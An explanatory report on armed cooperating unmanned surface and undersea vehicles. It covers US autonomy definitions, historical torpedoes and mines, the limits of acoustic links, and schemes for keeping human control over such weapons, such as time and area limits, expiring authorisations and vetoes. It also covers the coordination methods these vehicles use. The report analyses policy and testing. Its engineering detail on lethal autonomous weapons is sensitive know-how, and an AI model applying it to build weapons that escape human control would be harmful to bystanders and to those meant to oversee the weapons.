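# Autonomous lethal naval and undersea weapons: how cooperating unmanned systems are designed, tested and verified

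## What is a cooperating autonomous naval weapon?

A cooperating autonomous naval weapon is a group of armed, uncrewed vehicles that share information or divide tasks. Once activated, they can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Manufacturers and journalists often call such a group a swarm. Some of the vehicles travel on the surface (unmanned surface vessels, or USVs) and some below it (unmanned underwater vehicles, or UUVs). They range from craft that two sailors can lift over the side to submarines as long as a railway carriage, and there is no universal way to classify them, according to *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2023), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Navies have worked with most of these capabilities for decades, but combining them is newer and raises the question of how anyone could know beforehand that the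 group will attack the intended targets and nothing else.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous

Most of the debate uses American definitions from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning that a person watches and can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to popular phrases. A human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one, and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one.

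Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank contacts, time the shot and home in without help, provided that an operator chose what to attack.

Ukrainian crews have driven remotely steered explosive boats at Russian warships in the Black Sea. A person watches through the boat's camera, chooses the ship and steers. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous weapons, which would include such a boat. But the directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, and a boat that ends its run by exploding is arguably a munition. The boat is therefore either semi-autonomous or outside the policy, and in neither case is it autonomous. If engineers add software that finishes the run after jamming cuts the link, the boat becomes clearly semi-autonomous, as long as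 it keeps to the ship the operator chose.

The Department of Defense classes "fire and forget" munitions, such as homing torpedoes, as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends on where and when the crew fires. If the crew sends the same torpedo down a bearing in the hope that something hostile is there, no one has selected a target, and the torpedo better fits the definition of an autonomous weapon.

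The third case is an armed UUV that waits in a strait, compares passing contacts with stored signatures and attacks one that matches. It is an autonomous weapon even if a commander has restricted it to one class of submarine, because the directive counts a particular flotilla of enemy vessels as a specific target group, but not a general class or type of target. This section gives no American example because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed such weapons.

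The definitions are harder to apply when time passes between selection and attack. Just Security's 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a particular tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear under the directive whether the swarm may hunt single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. At sea the delay can be far longer. After six hours, a flotilla making 15 knots can be anywhere within 90 nautical miles of its last known position, and a slow UUV may need all of that time to get there. The vehicle's software then has to determine whether a contact is one of the ships that someone selected hours earlier.

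The two definitions also apply different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets, and semi-autonomous if its owners *intend* it to keep to an operator's selection. A vehicle that can select targets but is ordered not to seems to meet both definitions. Just Security describes an aerial example, the Altius drone, which the American firm Anduril marketed as having an operator "on the loop", although operators reportedly make the final decision on each engagement. The directive partly deals with this overlap by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous when officials decide what needs senior approval. The difference matters a good deal to testers, because they can observe a weapon's ability on a test range, but would have to look for its owners' intention in orders, training and perhaps a software setting.

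The directive's 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists excerpted at the time, had "a human operator" where the current text has "an operator". *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* lists the deletion among the revision's main novelties. The change has probably drawn more attention than it deserves, because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person, which leaves the meaning on paper almost the same.

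### Three abilities, and the weapons that had them first

The term "autonomous vessel" often leads people to conflate three abilities: steering without help, choosing targets without help, and dividing work within a group. A weapon can have any one of these without the others, as older naval weapons did.

Robert Whitehead, an English engineer, built the first self-propelled torpedo in 1866. It held its own depth, and later versions used a gyroscope to hold their course, but it could not select a target and hit whatever was in its path. A naval mine, by contrast, stays in place and explodes when a ship touches it or, in later designs, when a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure matches a setting.

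Homing torpedoes, which both sides used from 1943, combined steering with a crude form of target-seeking. The German T5 followed propeller noise and could home on the U-boat that fired it, so crews had orders to dive to 60 metres and fall silent after firing. This was an early use of a procedure to provide safety that the weapon could not, and the directive's condition for homing munitions relies on the same idea. During the Cold War, the US Navy's CAPTOR mine held a homing torpedo near the seabed and released it when its sensors detected a submarine. CAPTOR roughly fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, which was written decades later, but the Department of Defense excludes mines from the policy.

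By 1907, governments were already worried about weapons they could not recall. At The Hague that year, they agreed to ban torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target, and drifting contact mines that stay dangerous for more than an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them.

Dividing work among machines came last. According to Russian accounts, Soviet Granit anti-ship missiles, in service from the 1980s, could share target data within a salvo and spread their attack over several ships, though no public test record confirms this. Dividing work does not in itself make a group of vehicles a weapon, since unarmed vehicles can split a survey area between them. It also doesn't always involve selecting targets. If an operator selects a particular flotilla and the vehicles' software divides the ships among them, the group is still semi-autonomous under the directive's wording.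 But if the software then assigns a vehicle to a ship outside the flotilla, the group has selected a target.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that this assigning software should count as a weapon system in its own right, because people still read the definition as referring to the drone or the munition. The concern is sound, but fixing the problem may take less rewriting than the paper suggests. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which has long covered a weapon and all its related equipment, and arguably already includes command software.

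### Why the sea attracts autonomy

Seawater absorbs radio, so a submerged vehicle has no satellite positioning or ordinary data link. The usual substitute is sound, which carries little data and takes nearly seven seconds to travel ten kilometres through water. The vehicle may also be away for days. Popular Science's *Autonomous Underwater Robots Could Cause Deadly Accidents, Warns UN Think Tank* describes how a vehicle therefore works alone underwater, then surfaces to send its data and collect new instructions. A navy has to give the vehicle some autonomy for it to do anything between those contacts.

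Surface vessels need autonomy less than undersea vehicles do, because radio and satellite links work on the surface until someone jams them. CSIS notes that most uncrewed vehicles, including surface vessels, still depend on a continuous link to an operator and become nearly useless when they lose it. Endurance and navigation also limit them.

The other attraction of the sea is that it is relatively empty. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015) reported that experts expected fully autonomous weapons to appear first at sea because it is relatively "uncluttered". In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on experience as a US Army Ranger platoon leader to argue against handing lethal decisions to machines in ground combat, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work on the open ocean. This concession carries some weight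 because it comes from an opponent, but the experience behind it was in the mountains of Afghanistan, not at sea.

Some waters are uncluttered, such as the middle of the South Pacific, but navies also have reasons to fight over busy straits. The Dover Strait carries some 400 commercial ships a day, as well as ferries, yachts and fishing boats. Water that looks empty on a chart can also contain wrecks, rock, shoals of fish and layers of warm and cold water, all of which reflect or bend sound. In the Falklands War of 1982, trained Royal Navy crews killed whales that they had mistaken for Argentine submarines.

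### The parts of the system

A block diagram of a cooperating naval weapon has six parts. Five are in each vehicle, and the sixth, the operator station, is ashore or on a crewed ship.

| Part | What it does | How control can fail there |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Turns sonar, radar or camera signals into contacts, and estimates what each contact is | A wrong label travels onward as if it were a fact |
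| Navigation | Estimates the vehicle's own position and steers | The vehicle leaves its permitted area without registering it |
| Mission planning | Chooses routes and search patterns, and shares out tasks within the group | The software reaches a plan that nobody foresaw |
| Communications | Carries orders, status and contact reports | A recall order arrives late or never |
| Weapon authorisation | Keeps the weapon safe until every condition for release holds | No later barrier remains |
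| Operator station | Shows the group's status; takes target selections, limits and stop orders | The operator approves an out-of-date picture |

Sensing and navigation data go to the mission planner, which can then send a release request to the weapon authorisation component. Communications links the planner to the other vehicles and to the operator station. A semi-autonomous weapon and an autonomous one could have identical hardware and differ only in which target selections the authorisation component accepts. In a semi-autonomous weapon, it requires a selection that originated with a person at the operator station. In an autonomous weapon, it accepts a selection from the planner, within limits that people loaded before launch.

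An error in one part can also affect the others. The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask for more input. A UUV applies the area limit using its estimated position. If that estimate drifts by 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled, it is off by half a kilometre after 100 kilometres, and so is the boundary the vehicle observes. The vehicle can also pass this error to the rest of the group in its contact reports. Asking for more input requires a working link, so a vehicle that is deep and alone can comply only by breaking off.

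### The vocabulary of testing

The Department of Defense requires verification, validation, developmental testing and operational testing of these weapons, but its directive does not define the terms. The American Mark 14 torpedo of the Second World War helps explain all four, mostly because its makers carried them out poorly.

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. The Mark 14 torpedo was supposed to run at the depth the crew set. The Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, checked this with a recording instrument that had the same pressure error as the torpedo's depth control. The two readings agreed, so the test didn't reveal that the torpedo ran about ten feet too deep.

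Validation means checking that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. The torpedo had a magnetic exploder, meant to go off beneath a ship's keel. The exploder suited the earth's magnetic field off New England but was unreliable nearer the equator, where submarines went to fight and the field is different. Equipment like this can meet its full specification and still fail validation.

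Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still working on a system, to find faults and measure performance. For the exploder, it consisted of two live shots at an old submarine hulk in 1926, one of which did not go off. The Navy conducted no more live tests before the war.

Operational testing assesses whether a system is effective and suitable by having representative users operate it in realistic conditions. In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine crew fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Albany, Western Australia, and measured the depth of the holes. The test needed little more than the net, but it took place only after American crews had fired hundreds of torpedoes in combat.

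A simulator that rests on the same assumptions as the software under test can hide an error, as the faulty depth recorder did. Groups of vehicles also pose a problem that the Mark 14 did not, because some behaviour arises only when vehicles interact and will not appear when engineers test one alone. The directive calls for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" but does not prescribe a method.

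### What is public and what is secret

Policy is mostly public. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. No revised text had appeared publicly by early December, so the latest public version is still the one from 2023. Other governments also publish their standards, with different wording. An essay in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, describes both Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and the "meaningful human control" that 42 states called for in September 2025.

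The Office of Naval Research's *Undersea Weapons Program* page lists "cooperative autonomous swarm technology" among its fields of basic and applied research but does not describe it further. The US Navy's CLAWS project, which aims to develop an autonomous undersea weapon, belongs to the same field.

Little is publicly known about how well these weapons perform, because navies do not normally publish error rates, target signatures or the results of failed trials. Congress has required a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but the report goes to the defence committees. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly said so.

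The evidence is often even thinner outside the United States, including for weapons used in combat. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U, an aerial attack drone, as autonomous, and Just Security treats it as a working example. CSIS writes in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single platform, with Russia closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Analysts will find it harder to settle this question for a vehicle that sinks than for a drone whose wreckage falls on land.

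The available information is also skewed towards successes. Companies publicise demonstrations that go well, and Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. An outsider can judge whether a given test could expose a given fault, but usually cannot find out whether a navy ran that test or what the result was. Any verdict on a particular weapon, favourable or unfavourable, therefore has to stay conditional.

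## How can people control a weapon they cannot reach?

People can control an armed vehicle by sending it messages while it is away, or by deciding before launch what it may do. Messages travel slowly under water and often do not arrive, so people have to exercise most of their control over an undersea weapon before launch. Militaries and their critics disagree about whether setting limits in advance counts as human control.

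### Why radio fails and what sound offers

Seawater absorbs radio waves because its salt makes it conduct electricity. A signal at 1 kilohertz, far below any ordinary radio band, loses about 110 decibels over 100 metres, which leaves roughly a hundred-billionth of its power. The loss per metre grows with the square root of the frequency, so at 1 megahertz, where medium-wave stations broadcast, it is about 35 decibels. Navies transmit to submarines at around 20 kilohertz from enormous aerials on land, but these signals reach a few tens of metres down at most, carry little more than short text, and go only one way. Blue-green laser light also fades quickly, losing between 15 and 50 decibels over 100 metres.

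Sound at 1 kilohertz loses only about 7 decibels to absorption over 100 kilometres. Acoustic modems use higher frequencies, which can carry more data but lose more of the signal to absorption. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) gives their range as up to 20 kilometres.

Sound still makes a poor data link. According to the review *Underwater acoustic communications* (2025), it combines the bad reception of a mobile radio link with the long delay of a satellite one. A modem might have only 5 kilohertz of bandwidth. Echoes from the surface and the seabed arrive over tens of milliseconds, so each part of a message overlaps the next. A vehicle's movement also distorts the signal by shifting its frequency. Because sound in water travels about 200,000 times slower than radio waves, the proportional shift is about 200,000 times larger than it would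 be for radio at the same vehicle speed.

If a ship is 15 kilometres from its UUV, an acoustic message travelling at 1,500 metres a second takes 10 seconds each way. At 10 knots, the UUV covers about 5 metres a second, so it moves roughly 100 metres between sending a query and receiving an answer, even if the ship replies immediately.

The low data rate is a bigger obstacle to remote approval than the delay, which would often be tolerable because a hundred metres is a short distance at sea. At 1,000 bits a second, a plausible rate for this link, a 50-kilobyte sonar image takes nearly seven minutes to send, and the vehicle travels two kilometres in that time. The vehicle will more likely send a line of text with a label, a bearing and a confidence score, so the operator has to approve the software's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. Vehicles that share a channel also have to take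 turns sending, which lengthens the wait.

Relays can help people communicate with a weapon they cannot reach directly. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018), a civil robotics paper, describes operators who are unsure of the status and safety of several distant vehicles, and proposes passing messages through craft that can use more than one kind of link. For example, a surface vessel could receive an order by satellite and repeat it as sound. This works as long as the relay stays within acoustic range and nobody jams its radio.

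### The order that never arrives

A UUV that travels at 4 knots for three days can end up more than 500 kilometres from its launch point, far beyond the range of any acoustic modem on the ship that launched it. While it is deep, nobody can reach it until it comes up to listen. Suppose a commander authorises it on Monday to attack submarines in a certain area until Friday, and a ceasefire begins on Wednesday. The commander's staff send a cancellation at once, but the vehicle doesn't receive it because it is too deep, its receiver has failed, or someone is jamming the signal.

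Crewed submarines have also been hard to reach. On 4 May 1945, Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered German U-boats to stop attacking. Three days later U-2336 torpedoed two merchant ships off the Firth of Forth, and by most accounts its captain had not received the order.

The sender also can't be sure whether a cancellation has arrived. The vehicle can acknowledge it, but the acknowledgement may get lost, and so may any reply to it. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain they agree.

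Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, warn that a single missed message can mean "an effective loss of control of lethal force". They suggest that ships keep a tamper-resistant log of every message sent and received, possibly a blockchain, so that gaps become visible. Such a log would help investigators work out which orders the vehicle had received, but it would not get a missed order to the vehicle.

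Designers can't stop messages from getting lost, but they can decide whether a lost message leads to an attack. They can require the vehicle to receive a message before it attacks, so that a broken link prevents the attack. If the vehicle instead attacks unless someone tells it to stop, nobody can call off the attack while the link is broken.

### Limits that people set before launch

American policy already requires limits on time and area. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the original 2012 directive included the time limit and the 2023 revision added the area limit. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". But the directive sets no maximum for either, so one month across an entire sea would technically count as a limit.

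A time limit is the most dependable restriction because the vehicle needs only a clock to apply it. If permission to attack ends at noon on Friday, the weapon becomes safe then, whether or not anyone can reach it. But the limit has no effect before it expires, so if a ceasefire begins on Wednesday, the vehicle may still attack for two more days.

An area limit prevents attacks outside a boundary as long as the vehicle's estimate of its own position is right. Planners have to draw the boundary well inside the area where attacks are permitted, to allow for drift in that estimate and for the distance a torpedo can run after release. Ships that are not intended targets can still enter the bounded area.

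Time and area together determine how many ships pass the weapon. If a vehicle mistook one passing ship in 10,000 for a target, an invented rate, then a one-day order in water as busy as the Dover Strait, with its 400 commercial ships a day, would carry about a 4 per cent chance of at least one such mistake. A five-day order would carry about an 18 per cent chance. In a stretch of ocean with two ships a day, the five-day figure would be 0.1 per cent. Real errors would bunch together, since software that mistakes a ferry for a target once may do so on every crossing. Still, an order that is reasonable in quiet ocean can clearly be reckless in a busy strait.

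A commander can also restrict the weapon to one class of target. This guarantees only that the software will not attack a contact it has labelled as something else, so it gives no protection when the label is wrong. Even a correct label may not identify which navy a submarine belongs to, because Russia, China, India, Iran, Vietnam and Algeria all operate the Kilo class.

A vehicle can end its own mission in response to events it can measure. Brutzman and colleagues list several: a deadline passes, power runs low, equipment breaks, the search stops making progress, or friendly forces might be in danger. Engineers can confirm that these conditions are in the mission logic and test them in simulation. But no sensor on a UUV detects a ceasefire, and a fault that the vehicle's diagnostics miss won't end the mission. The list also includes an overriding order from a person, but a vehicle that is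 out of contact can't receive one.

Orders that expire unless someone renews them are better suited to the ceasefire. The vehicle leaves with permission to attack for, say, 24 hours, and needs a new message to extend it. To withdraw permission, the commander stops renewing it, and it runs out within a day even if every later message is lost. The vehicle has to receive messages but never has to transmit. Each renewal needs a digital signature and a number or date, or an enemy could record an old one and play it back.

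A weapon that disarms unless its permission is renewed will sometimes disarm when its owners want it armed. If each attempt at renewal has a 70 per cent chance of getting through, and the staff make three attempts a day, permission lapses by accident on 2.7 per cent of days. Over 30 days the chance of at least one lapse is about 56 per cent. This assumes that the attempts fail independently, but a jammer could block all three, and an enemy who knew of the arrangement would have good reason to try. Commanders will therefore want longer periods between renewals. If the vehicle has to stay out of contact for five days, its permission must last at least that long, and the expiring order becomes an ordinary time limit. Brutzman and colleagues mention "time-outs for delegation" among the rules that an order can contain, but no navy appears to have published a renewal period for an armed UUV.

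Designers must still choose what the vehicle does by default when it loses contact. Being out of contact is normal for a UUV, so the trigger has to be a missed scheduled contact, such as a broadcast that it did not receive at the set time. The vehicle might then make its weapon safe and carry on searching, or it might surface, go home or shut down. A fixed default lets people ashore predict what the vehicle is doing when they can't communicate with it. But the software can't distinguish a broken antenna from jamming, or from the loss of the ship that was due to transmit. An enemy can disarm the weapon by jamming its communications if the default is to hold fire, but its own side may be unable to stop it if the default is to carry on attacking.

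The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting new targets if communications were lost. It could engage only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The 2023 version lists degraded communications among the causes of failure but omits this rule. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon arguably implies the same restriction, but the explicit rule gave testers a definite requirement to check. Neither version specifies what a weapon with an autonomous mode should do by default when it loses communications.

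### Orders that a computer can check

The Naval Postgraduate School has probably made the most detailed public attempt to write such limits into a vehicle's orders. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints*, a position paper by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, states that people can supervise armed machines "without constant communications" if the orders include forbidden zones, time limits and permissions that the machine must have before it acts. The 2020 report turns this premise into a method. Raytheon, which makes torpedoes and missiles, paid for the work, and one of the report's three authors was an engineer there.

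A planner first divides the mission into phases, such as launch, search, approach and return. Each phase ends in success, failure or an exception, which includes a breach or threatened breach of an ethical constraint. The mission order states which phase follows each outcome. The planner writes the order in a structured command language that both officers and vehicle software can read. A program then converts it into simple logical statements and checks them for contradictions and missing prerequisites. Finally, the planner runs the mission in a simulator.

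The simplicity is deliberate. In the mid-1990s the school tested an underwater vehicle called Phoenix, whose software imitated the reasoning of a submarine commander. It worked at sea, but the researchers realised they could not, in general, prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they used much simpler logic and could check every possible outcome. If no phase repeats, an eight-phase mission with three outcomes per phase has at most 3⁸, or 6,561, sequences of outcomes, which a computer can check quickly. Missions at sea do repeat phases, however, which is one reason the method needs explicit conditions for ending a loop.

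The report applies the method to four scenarios, each harder to control than the one before:

- **Sailor overboard.** A vehicle finds and follows a sailor in the water close to the ship, where the crew can take manual control.
- **Lifeboat.** A vehicle tracks a drifting lifeboat beyond the horizon. Contact may fail, so the order has to include default behaviour.
- **Pirates.** Armed vehicles catch up with pirates who are attacking a merchant ship, and warn them off. An operator has to confirm who the pirates are and order lethal force before the vehicles can use it.
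- **Hospital ship.** An enemy makes a hospital ship appear to be giving off a warship's electronic signals.

The report describes two versions of the hospital ship scenario. In one, a swarm reacts directly to the signals and attacks the ship, which is a war crime. In the other, the vehicles check the signals against other information about the ship's identity and need a person's permission to use lethal force. They do not get permission, so they report the threat and start looking for whoever is responsible.

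Brutzman and colleagues conclude from this work that people can use well-defined orders and secure messages to keep control at long distances and for long periods, even when an enemy disrupts or fakes communications. They also propose four levels of qualification for uncrewed vehicles, from saving lives near the ship to using lethal force against a deceptive enemy.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which consists of logic checks and simulations. The report itself still calls for demonstrations of the method on all four missions and recommends experiments at sea as future work. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, an undated plan for follow-on research, still lists field experiments as a goal. The hospital ship comparison is closer to an illustration than a test, because only one version was given the safeguards. A logic check also can't establish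 whether the vehicle's information is true. A vehicle can follow a consistent order not to attack hospital ships and still attack one that its sensors have labelled a frigate.

The scenarios also omit the hardest case, in which a vehicle has advance permission to attack and has not communicated for days. The method allows a person to authorise lethal force "either in real-time or in advance", but in both armed scenarios someone confirms the target's identity before any attack. The report therefore offers better support for requiring approval than for doing without it.

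### Three ways to decide on an attack

A navy can require a person to approve each engagement, let the weapon attack unless a supervisor vetoes it, or authorise attacks in advance within limits. The acoustic link and the cancelled order affect these arrangements very differently.

| Arrangement | Acoustic link over 15 km | No contact for days | Cancellation gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each engagement | Works, at least 20 seconds after the vehicle asks | No attack | Only approvals already received still count |
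| Supervision with a veto | Works only if the vehicle waits well over 20 seconds | Attack goes ahead unsupervised | Attack goes ahead |
| Advance authorisation within limits | People can change or withdraw permission | Attack can go ahead within the limits | Attack can go ahead until permission runs out |

Requiring an operator's approval before each attack is the safest arrangement when the link fails, but even when the link works, the operator may not be able to cancel an approval in time. A cancellation sent five seconds after the approval arrives five seconds after it, by which time the vehicle may have fired. An approval should therefore apply to a single contact and lapse within a minute or so. The military disadvantage of requiring approval is that a vehicle that can't reach an operator can't attack at all.

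A veto is the arrangement least suited to the deep sea. The operator's thinking time is the vehicle's waiting period minus the time messages take to travel there and back. At 15 kilometres, the round trip takes 20 seconds, so if the vehicle announces an attack and waits 60 seconds, the operator has 40 seconds to read the message, decide and reply. If it waits 20 seconds or less, the operator has no time to veto the attack. And because the weapon attacks unless it receives a veto, it will also attack if the veto is lost on the way. A navy could make the weapon wait for a "no objection" message, but that would be the same as requiring approval.

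A veto makes more sense on the surface, where radio works, but it fails if someone jams the link. Scharre points out that the 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if people were on the spot to shut the weapon down by hand. The 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, which may have nobody aboard to do so. Because nobody can step in once the link is lost, testers would do better to treat a supervised weapon from the start as one authorised in advance.

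Advance authorisation is the only one of these arrangements designed for a vehicle that may have to attack after days of silence. But if a ceasefire begins, the vehicle remains dangerous until its permission expires. A navy could reduce this danger by authorising the vehicle in advance only to search and follow, and requiring it to come up for permission before it attacks. The vehicle might lose the target on the way up or give away its position, and commanders may not accept those risks in a war.

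### Is advance authorisation human control?

Governments have not settled this question. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

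*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) makes the most developed case that advance authorisation can be real control. Devitt starts from the advance care directive, in which people state what medical treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander could write an "advance control directive" for a weapon that will act too fast or too slowly for anyone to follow. One of Devitt's examples is a slow undersea mission. A person watching a vehicle cross deep ocean at a few knots soon stops paying attention, whereas people planning the mission beforehand can take their time and consult experts.

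Devitt thinks people would have to work with the weapon in development, exercises and trials before their signature is enough to authorise it. For slow missions, simulations would speed up events so that they could judge its decisions at a human pace. They would need to be confident that the weapon can identify legitimate targets, and would remain accountable for sending it.

American officials have made a related argument against using the word "control" at all. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes their example of an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve whatever the weapon recommends. This operator controls every strike but exercises hardly any judgment. The example also fits an operator on an acoustic link, who may see only a label and a confidence score. A commander who spends a week deciding where and when a weapon may attack could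 well exercise more judgment than an operator who approves 20 labels in a night.

Human Rights Watch replies that control includes both judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm, and someone who can't reach the weapon can't perform that act. It also objects that American policy calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment without defining them. The International Committee of the Red Cross, as Devitt summarises its position, wants effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation. A UUV that is out of contact for days allows none of these, unless its own timer counts as deactivation.

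Devitt's medical comparison has weaknesses too. Patients who write a directive accept risks to their own bodies, but the crew of a passing ship have not agreed to any risk from the weapon. A doctor reading the directive at the bedside can also notice that the situation isn't what the patient had in mind, while a weapon's software can detect only the exceptions that someone wrote into it. Devitt acknowledges that it is an open question whether such systems can be predictable enough, and proposes a way to draw up directives but does not specify what limits they should contain.

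Supporters of advance authorisation have a good argument against requiring physical control. Naval officers have fired weapons they could not call back since Whitehead's torpedo, and few people would say that a captain lacks control over a torpedo during its run. If control required the ability to stop a weapon at every moment, captains would also lack control over most shells and many missiles.

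The opponents' best reply is that circumstances can change before the weapon strikes. A torpedo usually runs for minutes towards something the crew has just observed, so what the captain knew on firing is probably still true when it hits. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues more generally that control over a projectile depends on how long the decision takes to have its effect, and on what might change in between. After five days the war may be over, or a ferry may be using the channel. The commander has also judged only a type of target, so nobody has judged the particular ship that the weapon finds.

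The reply is persuasive, but it is a stronger argument against long, loose authorisations than against advance authorisation in general. If a commander authorises attacks for one hour, in water that the navy has just searched and closed to traffic, the decision is hard to distinguish from firing a torpedo. If the authorisation lasts a month and covers a busy strait, the commander has mostly agreed to accept whatever the software does. Between these extremes, much depends on how long the facts behind the decision are likely to stay true, and the authorisation should expire before those facts are likely to change.

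## How do the vehicles work together, and how does that fail?

The vehicles cooperate by exchanging short messages about their positions, what they have found and which tasks they are taking. Under water these messages are infrequent and delayed, so vehicles often act on different information, and the group can fail in ways that a single vehicle can't. Navies publish little about how they organise armed groups, but civil and academic researchers openly describe their methods for survey and inspection vehicles, which face the same acoustic limits.

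### Sharing positions

An underwater vehicle estimates its position by dead reckoning, which means tracking its speed and heading from a known starting point, so small errors accumulate. *BIND-USBL* (Kedia, Makam and colleagues, 2026) simulates vehicles with low-cost motion sensors, whose position error grows by roughly 150 metres an hour under the model's assumptions. The proposed remedy is to station surface vessels with satellite positioning around the survey area. The underwater vehicle sends a ping, a surface vessel works out the range and direction it came from, and the vehicle receives its corrected position by sound. The paper concludes that long gaps between these fixes do more harm than inaccuracy in any single fix.

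Vehicles can also correct one another's position estimates, but they risk double counting. Suppose vehicle A sends its estimate to B, which merges it with its own and sends the result back. If A's software treats the reply as new evidence, its confidence rises even though neither vehicle has taken a new measurement. *Resilient and consistent multirobot cooperative localization with covariance intersection* (2021) avoids this by taking a weighted average of the information in the two estimates instead of adding it together, so the merged estimate is never more certain than the evidence supports. However, the group loses some accuracy whenever the two estimates were in fact independent.

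### Six vehicles on one channel

If two vehicles transmit at once, their signals can overlap at a receiver and destroy both messages. Vehicles commonly avoid this by taking turns, which engineers call time-division multiple access.

Suppose six UUVs spread over 15 kilometres take turns reporting by sound. Each turn lasts 12 seconds, 2 for the message and 10 for the sound to reach the farthest vehicle, so a full cycle takes 72 seconds. Each vehicle's information about the others can therefore be up to 72 seconds old, plus the time the last report took to arrive. At 10 knots, a vehicle travels about 370 metres in 72 seconds. If one report is lost, the gap between reports doubles to 144 seconds.

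Transmission takes up only a sixth of the cycle, and the rest is waiting. Six vehicles within 1.5 kilometres of each other could finish a cycle in 18 seconds, whereas twelve vehicles spread over the original 15 kilometres would need 144. Kedia and colleagues save time by letting two vehicles share a turn if no surface vessel is close enough to receive both. *Improving Robustness and Deployability in Distributed MPC Formation Control* (Wengle and Varagnolo, 2024) mentions schedules that put several messages in the water at once. Such schemes depend on knowing roughly how far apart the vehicles are.

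Taking turns also requires a shared clock. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts 1.7 seconds a day. After two days without correction, a vehicle's messages would start to collide with its neighbour's at some receivers. Real schedules include spare time in each turn, which lengthens the cycle further.

Wengle and Varagnolo point out that many published methods for group control assume instant, two-way, reliable links, and warn that these methods "may not work at all" at sea. Their own work is more realistic, but its examples use short links with delays of tens of milliseconds, so it doesn't cover a group spread over 15 kilometres.

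### Who divides the tasks

A central coordinator, which may be a ship or one of the vehicles, collects reports from every vehicle, computes a plan for the group and broadcasts it. This can give the best plan because one computer has all the information, but the group depends on that computer and its link.

In a group with a leader, one vehicle sets the course, depth or timing, and the followers adjust to it. *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (Durrant, Meyers and colleagues, 2025) describes a small fleet in which the leader requests each follower's position, depth and status in turn. The link carries 30 bytes every four seconds, and the reply uses 28 of them. If a follower doesn't reply within four seconds, the leader moves on to the next. That limit suits a lake, but at 15 kilometres a reply takes at least 20 seconds, so the leader would skip every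 working follower.

Decentralised groups, which have no leader, often divide tasks by auction. In *Mapping-Guided Task Discovery and Allocation for Robotic Inspection of Underwater Structures* (2026), each robot calculates how much distance a task would add to its route and sends its neighbours a bid based on that distance. If inspecting a pillar adds 40 metres to one robot's route and 90 to another's, the first should get the task. The robots all compare bids by the same rule, and each drops any task for which a neighbour has made a better bid.

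For six vehicles on the 72-second cycle, the costs look roughly like this:

| Arrangement | Messages for one decision | An ordinary member fails | The vehicle in charge fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central coordinator | Five reports and one plan: 72 seconds | Coordinator plans again without it | No new plan until another vehicle takes over |
| Leader with followers | One if the leader only announces, ten if it questions all five followers: 12 to 120 seconds | Leader skips it | Followers keep to their last instruction or need a new leader |
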